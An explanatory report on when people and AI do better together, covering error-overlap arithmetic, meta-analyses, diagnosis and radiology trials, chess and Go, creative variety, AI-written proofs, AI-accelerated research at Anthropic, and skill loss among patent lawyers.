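Say that a person answers 70% of questions correctly and an AI 80%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a question the AI gets wrong is no harder than average for the person. Out of 100 questions, they would get these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

At least one of them is right on 94 questions. Someone who could always tell which answer to trust would therefore score 94%, 14 points better than the AI alone. Someone who picked between the two answers at random would score 75%, which is worse than the AI alone.

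The combined score depends on the 38 questions where either the person or the AI is right and the other is wrong. The AI is right on 24 of these, or 63%, so a person who always defers to it only matches its score. To beat the AI, the person has to choose correctly on more than 63% of them. Overruling it whenever they disagree would bring the score back down to 70%, which is what the person scores alone.

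A person can still improve on the AI's score without being the better judge overall, if they recognise a few cases in which their own answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. If they overrule the AI on only 10 of the 38 questions and are right on 7 of those, the joint score is 84%.

The possible gain also depends on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. If the person is right only on questions the AI also gets right, choosing between their answers can't beat the AI's 80%. If they never fail on the same question, someone who always chose the correct answer would score 100%. A person who makes different mistakes from the AI can therefore help more than a more accurate person who makes the same ones.

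A person can add less to a more accurate AI. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while the person's stays at 70%, and their errors are independent. The person is then right and the AI wrong on only 3.5 questions in 100, while the AI is right and the person wrong on 28.5. Always picking the correct answer when they disagree would raise accuracy above the AI's by 3.5 points instead of 14, and picking at random would lower it by 12.5 points instead of 5. A person who keeps overruling the AI as often as before will do more harm as the AI improves, even though their own ability hasn't changed.

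### What experiments with all three arms have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images or predict risks, rather than language models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

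Vaccaro and colleagues call the first result "human augmentation", a looser use of the term than the one here. A person who copies the AI's answers without reading them would count as augmented if the AI is better than they are.

The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the new review, which AI agents carry out and keep up to date. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 SD, but again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical combined result would fall at about the 36th percentile of the better one's results alone.

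The first figure comes from 451 experiments and the second from only 54. The other 88% of the experiments either didn't measure how the AI did alone or didn't report the result, so they don't show whether the person contributed anything. The 54 may also be unusual, since researchers are probably more likely to test the AI alone when it can plausibly do the whole task.

The method of comparison exaggerates the shortfall, but by far too little to explain all 0.35 SD. The benchmark is the higher of the person's and the AI's scores, and when scores are noisy, the higher one is partly due to luck. If the person and the AI were equally good, and each average came from 50 scores, the benchmark would be about 0.08 SD too high. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20 SD.

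Results varied widely between experiments, and some of the variation followed patterns. AI raised people's performance most where the AI alone was better than the people, mainly on tasks that involved making a decision, as one would expect if people were moving toward the AI's answers. Complementarity was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People improved more over their unaided performance when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test, because they looked at many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

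The agents' own errors are another concern, though probably a minor one. An auditing agent that used another company's model agreed with 90% of the sampled decisions about which abstracts to keep, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in 30 papers. A bigger limitation is that the review includes only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review is slow, so most of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026.

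*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual references, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. This suggests that GPT-4 was very useful for diagnosis but that the physicians did not make use of it, which a comparison of the two physician groups alone would have missed. Prompting may explain some of the gap, because the researchers carefully wrote the prompt for the AI-only arm, while the physicians wrote their own.

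### Why good advice did not help radiologists

Goh and colleagues could not say exactly where the physicians went wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023, comes closer with an experiment on professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays with or without an AI tool's predictions, and with or without contextual information such as the patient's clinical history. The tool, which predates today's general-purpose models, was given only the image. It was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their performance, while the contextual information did.

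Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors in how the radiologists combined the evidence. One was giving the AI's prediction too little weight. If a radiologist puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 30% and a more accurate tool puts it at 80%, she should move her estimate a long way toward 80%. If she moves it only to 40%, she will usually make the same decision as before.

The other error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and would also triple the odds on its own. If she counts both, she gets odds of 9 to 4, or about 69%. The right answer is still about 43%, because the AI's prediction adds no new evidence.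 Counting the shadow twice can make her too sure when the AI's prediction matches her view and too slow to change her mind when it doesn't.

Unless people can learn to avoid these errors, Agarwal and colleagues conclude, the best arrangement is to send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This sounds like giving up on collaboration, but it can still produce complementarity. With invented numbers that give the same overall accuracy as before:

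| | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 routine cases | 72 | 56 |
| 20 cases that depend on the patient's history | 8 | 14 |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 70 |

Sending the routine cases to the AI and the rest to the person gives 72 + 14, or 86 right answers, which is 6 more than the AI gets alone. The person doesn't have to weigh the AI's opinion against their own, but does have to sort the cases correctly before seeing any answers. Sorting is easier when a visible feature separates the two groups, such as a mention of earlier surgery in a patient's file, and harder on a jagged frontier, where the difference isn't visible.

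The radiologists saw predictions without reasons, so the result may not carry over to tools that explain their output. A language model can list the findings on the image that led to its prediction, and the radiologist can then check whether she has already taken them into account. But a fluent explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer, as the more convincing wrong recommendations at BCG suggest.

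### What happened in chess

For years, chess was the standard example of people and computers doing better together. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, 4–0 in fast games without computers. A month later the two played a match in which both could consult a computer, and it ended 3–3. Six games prove little, but Kasparov believed that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating.

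In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov later wrote that people with ordinary computers beat Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time. The winners were two American amateurs who ran several programs at once and were good at choosing which positions the programs should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either the player or the machine.

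Those computers calculated well but sometimes misjudged plans that took many moves to work. Good players could recognize the positions where they were right and the computer was wrong, and there were enough of these for a person's help to improve the computer's play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat one of the best conventional programs, partly by making the kind of long-term sacrifices that people had once thought machines couldn't make. Later programs combined both approaches, and a person who overrules one of them is now usually making a mistake.

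Correspondence chess is the closest remaining equivalent to freestyle chess. Players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them use computers. At the highest level, nearly all games now end in draws. The players may still add something, because both sides have similar programs and a draw can hide a small difference. A cleaner test would set a person with a program against the same program alone, with equal time and hardware, but serious matches of that kind have become rare.

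Chess suggests that a person can improve on a machine's play for years after the machine becomes the stronger player, but that this benefit can then shrink to almost nothing. Chess is also close to the worst case for the human partner, because the goal never changes, both players see the whole board, and nobody has to answer to a patient or a client for the result.

### The models of 2026

In diagnosis, AI has moved well ahead of general physicians on difficult written cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an *orchestrator*, software that directs a language model through a task in steps. As KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains, it decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise its view, by simulating a panel of experts. The study, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026, used 304 unusually hard cases from the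 *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The study reports comparisons between MAI-DxO and individual physicians, but none with physicians using it, so it shows which is better alone but not whether the two would do better together. If their errors on the hard cases were independent, someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would score 89%, 6 points above the AI. But in cases where only one of them was right, it would be the physician only about one time in ten, so a doctor would need a very good reason to overrule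 MAI-DxO. The actual gain may be even smaller, since cases the AI gets wrong are probably also hard for physicians.

"Alone" also needs a definition, as much for the AI as for the physicians, who gained 14 points from references. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, found that OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of cases right by itself while ordering tests worth an average of $7,850 per case. With the orchestrator, the system got 79.9% right for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. The orchestrator raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. So software already does some of what a physician might add to the model, such as offering a second opinion or checking whether a test is worth the money.

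The next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will use real patients instead of simulated cases. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and the study will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. As described, though, the study again compares MAI-DxO and physicians working separately.

Trials in research and programming are losing the comparison group that works without AI. Programmers' reluctance to work without it skewed METR's second trial, so Becker, Rush and colleagues rethought their method in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, avoids the problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model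 further training. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

The 1.8 figure compares one model with another, not AI with no AI, so the speed-up over working unaided could be much larger. It also doesn't measure what the people added. At one extreme, Fable 5 might be a better partner, interpreting a researcher's idea correctly the first time and testing it properly. At the other, it might be able to do nearly all of the optimisation by itself, with the researcher mostly approving its steps. Either would reduce the hours of human work needed to reach a given result. Comparing these joint results with those of Fable 5 working alone on the same task, with the same computing budget and elapsed time, would distinguish the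 two. If Fable 5 alone got as far, the 1.8 would measure progress in automation.

If AI is clearly better than a person without AI, a test of complementarity would need only two arms, a person with AI and AI alone. Losing the human-only arm therefore harms studies of complementarity less than studies of speed-ups. The loss would matter more on work where people are still better than AI, because the person with AI must then be compared with a person alone.

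AI alone still does worse than people at some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

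A model that can't do a whole task to an employee's standard can still be useful for parts of it, so people and AI seem most likely to complement each other in these settings. Performance here is also hard to measure. A program can check whether a script runs faster, but only METR's staff could judge whether a proposed test was useful, and they might have preferred tests that resembled their own. Developers can more easily train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which helps to explain why models lag on tasks that require judgment, but people's advantage there may not last.

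### What a less accurate person can still add

A person whose answers are less accurate than the AI's may still have something the AI lacks, most obviously information. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on another diagnosis study, in which the AI worked from text alone. Clinicians also have images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor may notice that a patient winces when standing up, or answers only after glancing at her husband.

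It is less obvious how the doctor should use this information. If she overrules the AI because of it, she relies on her weaker judgment as well as her better information. If she types it in and asks again, the AI can judge everything they both know about the case. If the reasoning from the radiology experiment applies here, asking again will often work better. Her job then changes from making the diagnosis to noticing what matters, which takes its own expertise because nobody can type in every detail of an examination. Her advantage in information also shrinks as AI systems become able to see and hear the patient directly.

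More accurate predictions can't settle what the goal should be. Two treatments may offer a patient a longer life with more pain or a shorter one with less. An AI may predict both outcomes better than any doctor, but someone may still have to ask her which she prefers. In a trial where every arm starts with the same goal, choosing the goal well can't raise anyone's score. METR's researchers, for example, decided before any participant began that the script should run faster, rather than use less memory or be easier to read. Such trials therefore understate what people add in jobs where much of the work is deciding what to aim for.

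But this contribution may take very little time. If a client can state what she wants in five minutes and the AI can do the rest, she is still essential, but she may not need a professional. The professional adds something if clients need good questions to work out what they want. A three-arm trial could test whether AI can ask those questions equally well.

Accountability is the remaining reason to keep a person involved. When a diagnosis is wrong, the patient can complain about a doctor, a court can question her and a hospital can retrain or dismiss her. The doctor does not have to be more accurate than the AI for this, but she must have had a real chance of catching the mistake. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI diagnoses a day and cannot tell which are wrong takes the blame for mistakes without protecting patients from them.

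Requiring a person to make the final decision can also raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well they choose. In the example of the 70% person and the 80% AI, the pair scores 14 points higher than the AI alone if the person always recognizes the right answer when either of them has it. It scores 5 points lower if the person picks at random, and 10 points lower if they always prefer their own answer. The prospect of blame can make people choose worse. A doctor who expects more trouble for following a mistaken AI than for making the same mistake herself has a reason to overrule it too often, while one who expects less trouble for following it has a reason never to overrule it.

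Even a person who chooses well may cost too much. The reviewer who raised the joint score from 80% to 84% had to look at all 100 answers. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours for four more right answers, or about four hours for each. A hospital might pay for that on cancer scans, but a shop would not for product descriptions. It would be cheaper to make a named person answerable for the system's overall error rate, with the power to check samples and withdraw the system from whole categories of cases, without having to review every answer.

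## Whether the best work gets better

Average quality is a good measure for a support centre, where every customer needs a decent answer. But a toy company that considers a hundred designs may make only the best one, and a conjecture needs only one correct proof. In work like this, AI could raise the average and still make the best result worse.

### The best of many attempts

The quality of the best attempt depends on how many independent attempts there are, their average quality, and how much they vary. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent attempts will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

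Suppose a company collects 100 designs and will sell only the best one. Without AI, the designs average 50 points with a standard deviation (SD) of 10, so the best should score about 50 + 2.5 × 10, or 75. Now suppose AI raises the average to 60 but cuts the SD to 5, because it gives all the designers similar advice. The best of 100 should then score about 60 + 2.5 × 5, or 72.5. The average design is 10 points better, but the one the company will sell is about 2.5 points worse.

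| Number of designs | Expected best without AI | Expected best with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 65 | 68 |
| 100 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 76 |

With fewer than about 27 designs, the higher average matters more and AI improves the winner. Above that, the wider spread matters more.

AI also makes designs easier to produce, so it may be fairer to compare 100 designs made without AI to a much larger number made with it. In this example, the best of about 470 designs made with AI would match the best of 100 made without it, and the best of 1,000 would be better.

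That holds only if the designs are independent. Suppose all 1,000 build on the same AI suggestion, and half the variance in quality (the square of the SD) comes from how good that suggestion is. The SD among the designs is then only about 3.5, and the expected best falls from 76 to 71.5. About 55 independent designs would have the same expected best.

A wide spread in quality is valuable only if someone can also recognise the best design. If the company's ratings correlate only 0.5 with true quality, picking the top-rated of 100 designs captures half of the possible gain over an average design. The chosen design would then average 62.5 without AI and about 66 with it, so AI would help after all.

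AI doesn't always narrow the spread of scores. On the BCG shoe task, scores were higher on average and more spread out with GPT-4 than without it. If those scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of 100 answers rises from about 5.5 to 7.2.

### Do people with AI have the same ideas?

The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) separates the novelty of a single work from the variety of a collection. Novelty is how far a work departs from what came before, and variety is how much the works differ from each other. AI can increase novelty while reducing variety, if it leads everyone to the same new idea.

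A hundred very different toys could all be equally good, so variety doesn't guarantee a wide spread in quality. But similar ideas tend to succeed or fail together, which means less variety leaves fewer independent attempts.

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Their short stories were individually more creative but more similar to each other. According to One Useful Thing, less creative writers who had five AI ideas scored about as well as more creative ones. The AI ideas therefore mainly raised the limit of what weaker writers could produce.

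A brainstorming study that Youngblood and colleagues describe found a more extreme loss of variety. Participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The ideas from people working without AI were all unique, while 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Individual users may not notice the problem. In another experiment in the review, each person's ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with a different creativity tool, but the group's ideas became more alike. Youngblood and colleagues attribute this to everyone using the same model, which tends to give its most likely answers. An inventor working alone loses little, but a company that collects ideas from 100 employees gets far fewer than 100 independent attempts.

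If shared sampling is the cause, the company could give its employees different models. Mixing people and AI may also help. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose and rewrote each other's stories. AI-only networks produced the most varied stories at first, but mixed networks overtook them in later rounds. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots that others could build on.

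These studies mostly measure similarity, which is only indirect evidence about the best work. More direct evidence comes from a meme-captioning contest in which the top entries were compared. People with AI had more ideas and put in less effort. The funniest captions came mostly from people working without AI, but people with AI took the top places for creativity and shareability.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In 2024, they worked on real product problems, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. The researchers randomly assigned some of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with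 AI 0.39 higher.

On average, then, a colleague added almost nothing for someone who already had AI. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a solution that ranked in the top 10%. If every group's scores had the same spread, the averages alone would put about 12% of the solutions from each AI group in the top 10%, and about 6% of those from individuals without AI. A lead for pairs over individuals with AI would therefore mean that the pairs' scores were more spread out, perhaps because the second specialist sometimes saw a possibility that the first specialist and the AI had missed. In this case, the output ceiling rose most for teams. Ranking in the top 10% is still a much lower bar than producing the single best solution, and newer models might supply more of what the colleague did.

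Publishing is an example of what happens when the number of attempts grows. Youngblood and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books written with AI help rose from almost none of the new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025. The number of new releases on Amazon roughly tripled. Average quality fell, but there were more moderately good books, and the estimated value readers got beyond what they paid rose by about 7%.

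The formula helps explain why the gain came from moderately good books. If attempts all come from the same bell curve, tripling their number triples the number expected to meet any given standard. But increasing attempts from 1,000 to 3,000 raises the expected best by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Extra books don't make the best book worse unless they drive good authors out or make their work harder to find. They also don't show that any particular author has improved.

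### What Go players learned from superhuman programs

In all of these experiments, people could use AI while they worked. Professional Go players study with AI but compete without it, so their games show whether AI can raise the limit of people's own skill.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and by the following year players could train with superhuman programs of their own. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

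Researchers scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's top-rated move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player loses 3 points out of 100 and scores 97. Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues define a novel move as the first move that makes a game different from every earlier game in the database. Before superhuman AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After superhuman AI arrived, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so novel moves were only 0.09 points worse.

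Players might simply have memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by looking at situations where memorised moves would be of little use:

- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had already departed from every earlier one.
- Players also made better replies when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred sequence.

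Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Players seem to have learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions.

It is harder to show that AI caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the novel moves led to better play or merely appeared at the same time.

Some changes in professional play began before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the different parts of the board depend on each other, so that one move can affect several fights at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this measure was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. AlphaGo can't have started that rise, though weaker Go programs were already improving by then. The measure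 also captures the complexity of games rather than how well they are played. Human players still make more errors as the number of fights grows, while strong programs' error rates seem to stay low.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Beheim found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in how players open the game. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Someone who looked only at the years around 2016 might attribute all of that decline to AI.

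But *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a large and sudden loss of variety in the first eight moves in each corner of the board after Go players got access to a strong program in 2017. The four most common patterns had made up 8% to 13% of play for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%. A standard measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The most common new pattern had almost never appeared before.

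The two studies may disagree largely because they measure different things. Beheim focused on the first two moves of the game, which can stay much the same while the sequences that follow change completely.

Chess players also seem to lose variety. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that players who had received more AI feedback used a narrower range of openings as a group. It argues that AI was the cause, based on changes to an online platform's feedback feature.

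In Go, quality rose while variety fell. The goal is fixed and a program can estimate which openings are better, so players lose little by dropping the weaker ones. They now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later, less predictable stages of the game. A toy company has no program that can estimate which design will sell, so it has more reason to keep a wide range of ideas.

Karlsson points out that the curves in the study by Shin and colleagues show the average and its uncertainty, not how the gains were distributed, so they can't show whether the best players improved or the others caught up. Choi, Kang and colleagues provide a partial answer. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 67% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 53% among the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that stronger players learned more because the program's moves come without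 explanations, and it takes a lot of knowledge to see why a move is good and how to follow it up. Using the new patterns more doesn't prove that the top players improved more. But even the average professional is among the strongest players in the world, so a rise in the professional average is good evidence that AI raised the skill ceiling of people near the top.

An experiment suggests that such gains can outlast the AI. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Youngblood and colleagues, 2025), people learned from earlier participants how to solve a problem. Only 1 in 600 people working alone found one counterintuitive strategy. When the researchers put three AI agents that used it into the first generation, it spread to people and survived through four further generations without AI. This raised the limit of what the group could do.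 But people will copy a strategy only if they can see that it works, which is easier in a game with a score than in most jobs.

### Proofs and understanding

AI has now produced mathematical results that people had sought for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

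The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Those minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid in roughly *n*³ steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs a number of them that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

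This raised the field's output ceiling, because mathematicians now have a theorem that nobody had managed to prove before. It would raise mathematicians' skill ceiling only if they learned something from the proofs that they could use elsewhere.

That distinction is central to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, issued in September 2026. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, said in June that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics" (Leiden University, 2026).

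Solving a hard problem used to work as a proxy for greater human understanding, because people had to understand more to do it. Someone who wanted to prove VP ≠ VNP, for example, had to develop new ideas, and could then teach them to others and apply them to other problems. An AI system can produce an equally correct proof without anyone gaining that understanding, and Lean can confirm that the proof is correct without a person following the argument.

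One reply is that a theorem can be useful to people who don't understand its proof. A researcher who knows there is no shortcut for computing the permanent can stop looking for one. How convincing this reply is depends on whether one values mathematics for its results or for what mathematicians learn, and no experiment can settle that.

The other reply is that understanding may come later. Go programs gave players good moves without reasons, and players still learned from them. A proof helps more than a Go move because it contains every step of the argument, though a long proof may not make clear which ideas matter. But Go players had strong reasons to study the programs, since they had to compete without them. A mathematician who can ask AI for the next proof has less reason to work through the last one.

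The VP ≠ VNP proofs are too recent to show whether they have raised the limit of what mathematicians can do themselves. One sign that they had would be people using ideas from the proofs to solve related problems without AI.

### Faster research at Anthropic

AI research is harder to judge, because it has no single famous problem whose solution would show that the best work has improved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than before. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data.

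METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

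That figure depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

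AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guesses it is about 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times as fast if researchers still had to wait for experiments to finish or decide which ones to run.

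If METR is right, the limit has risen for Anthropic as an organisation, which can now build a better model by a given date than it could have at its earlier pace. The estimate doesn't show whether its best researchers have better ideas than before or just test more of them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this could soon change.

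## What people can do without AI after working with it

Unlike professional Go players, who compete without AI, most people who use it in their jobs never have to work without it. Whether they become more or less capable on their own depends on two opposing effects of AI.

### How AI can teach and how it can prevent learning

AI can teach people by showing and explaining good examples and by commenting on their attempts. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an early test with 274 people. Those who got mathematics hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Hints from human tutors did no better than ChatGPT's.

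But AI can also do the part of a task that people learn from. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a well-known finding in psychology that the most lasting learning often comes from the parts of a task that feel hard, such as recalling a fact or finding your own mistake. If AI does those parts, the work goes more smoothly, but the person learns less from it.

People can fail to build skill even when they make sensible choices, as *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out. Suppose a junior is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 95% of the time. On any single question, the junior should follow the AI. But a junior who always does so misses practice that might have raised their accuracy to 90% within a few years. The AI would still be more accurate, so the practice is useful only if the junior can catch some of the AI's mistakes or sometimes has to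 work without it.

In *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist Cotton and the education researcher Scholle-Cotton argue that the beginners whose output gains most from AI may be the least likely to become experts. Good output gives beginners the illusion that they understand the work. It also misleads their employers, who often treat early output as a sign of long-run potential. A beginner who takes the time to master the subject may lose a promotion to one who lets AI do more of the work.

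Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one, and detecting each takes a different comparison. Suppose a trainee scores 40 today and would score 60 after a year of ordinary work, but reaches only 45 after a year with AI. Because the trainee still improved, only a comparison with trainees who worked without AI would reveal the problem. If an expert's score falls from 80 to 70, a test before and after could detect the loss. Fan notes that the same person can be an expert in one subject and a beginner in another. A programmer with 20 years of experience is still a beginner with an unfamiliar programming library.

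### Patent lawyers after 90 days with AI

The patent trial by Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues is one of the few studies to combine months of real work with AI, a test without it and blind grading by experts. Google invited 24 law firms that regularly handle its patents, and 11 took part, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary. The researchers grouped each firm's lawyers by experience, then randomly assigned 90 to the AI group and 43 to the control group.

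The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google writing assistant. It could rewrite a selected passage, add a new one, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the trial, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and changed its default chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lawyers did three test tasks:

1. After about 10 days, they drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings. The AI group could use InFlow.
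2. After about 90 days, they did a harder drafting task under the same rules.
3. Also after about 90 days, they corrected a flawed patent draft, a task lawyers call redlining. Nobody could use AI.

Redlining a patent draft tests judgment because the draft can read well and still fail to protect the invention. Reviewers look for problems such as "patent profanity", patent lawyers' term for words like "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow the protection.

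Six attorneys at a separate firm graded the work. Two of them, chosen at random, scored each piece without knowing whether its author had used AI. They judged whether the patent would hold up in court, described the invention accurately and clearly, was complete, and had claims as broad as the rules allow. The two graders agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.59.

| Task | Could the AI group use AI? | AI group compared with control group |
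|---|---|---|
| Drafting, 10 days | Yes | +0.34 SD |
| Drafting, 90 days | Yes | +0.38 SD |
| Redlining, 90 days, seniors | No | +0.45 SD |
| Redlining, 90 days, juniors | No | No average gain, wider spread |

Juniors gained more than seniors on the drafts. On the redlining task, according to Google Research, juniors who had used AI had more high scores and more low scores than the control group. Some juniors may have learned from the tool while others fell behind, and the two effects may have cancelled out in the average.

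Autor told Lichtenberg that this "skill-disequalizer" effect arose because only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills. This is plausible, because a senior lawyer who notices what is wrong with an AI draft practices reviewing each time, while a junior who can't see the faults learns much less from the same draft.

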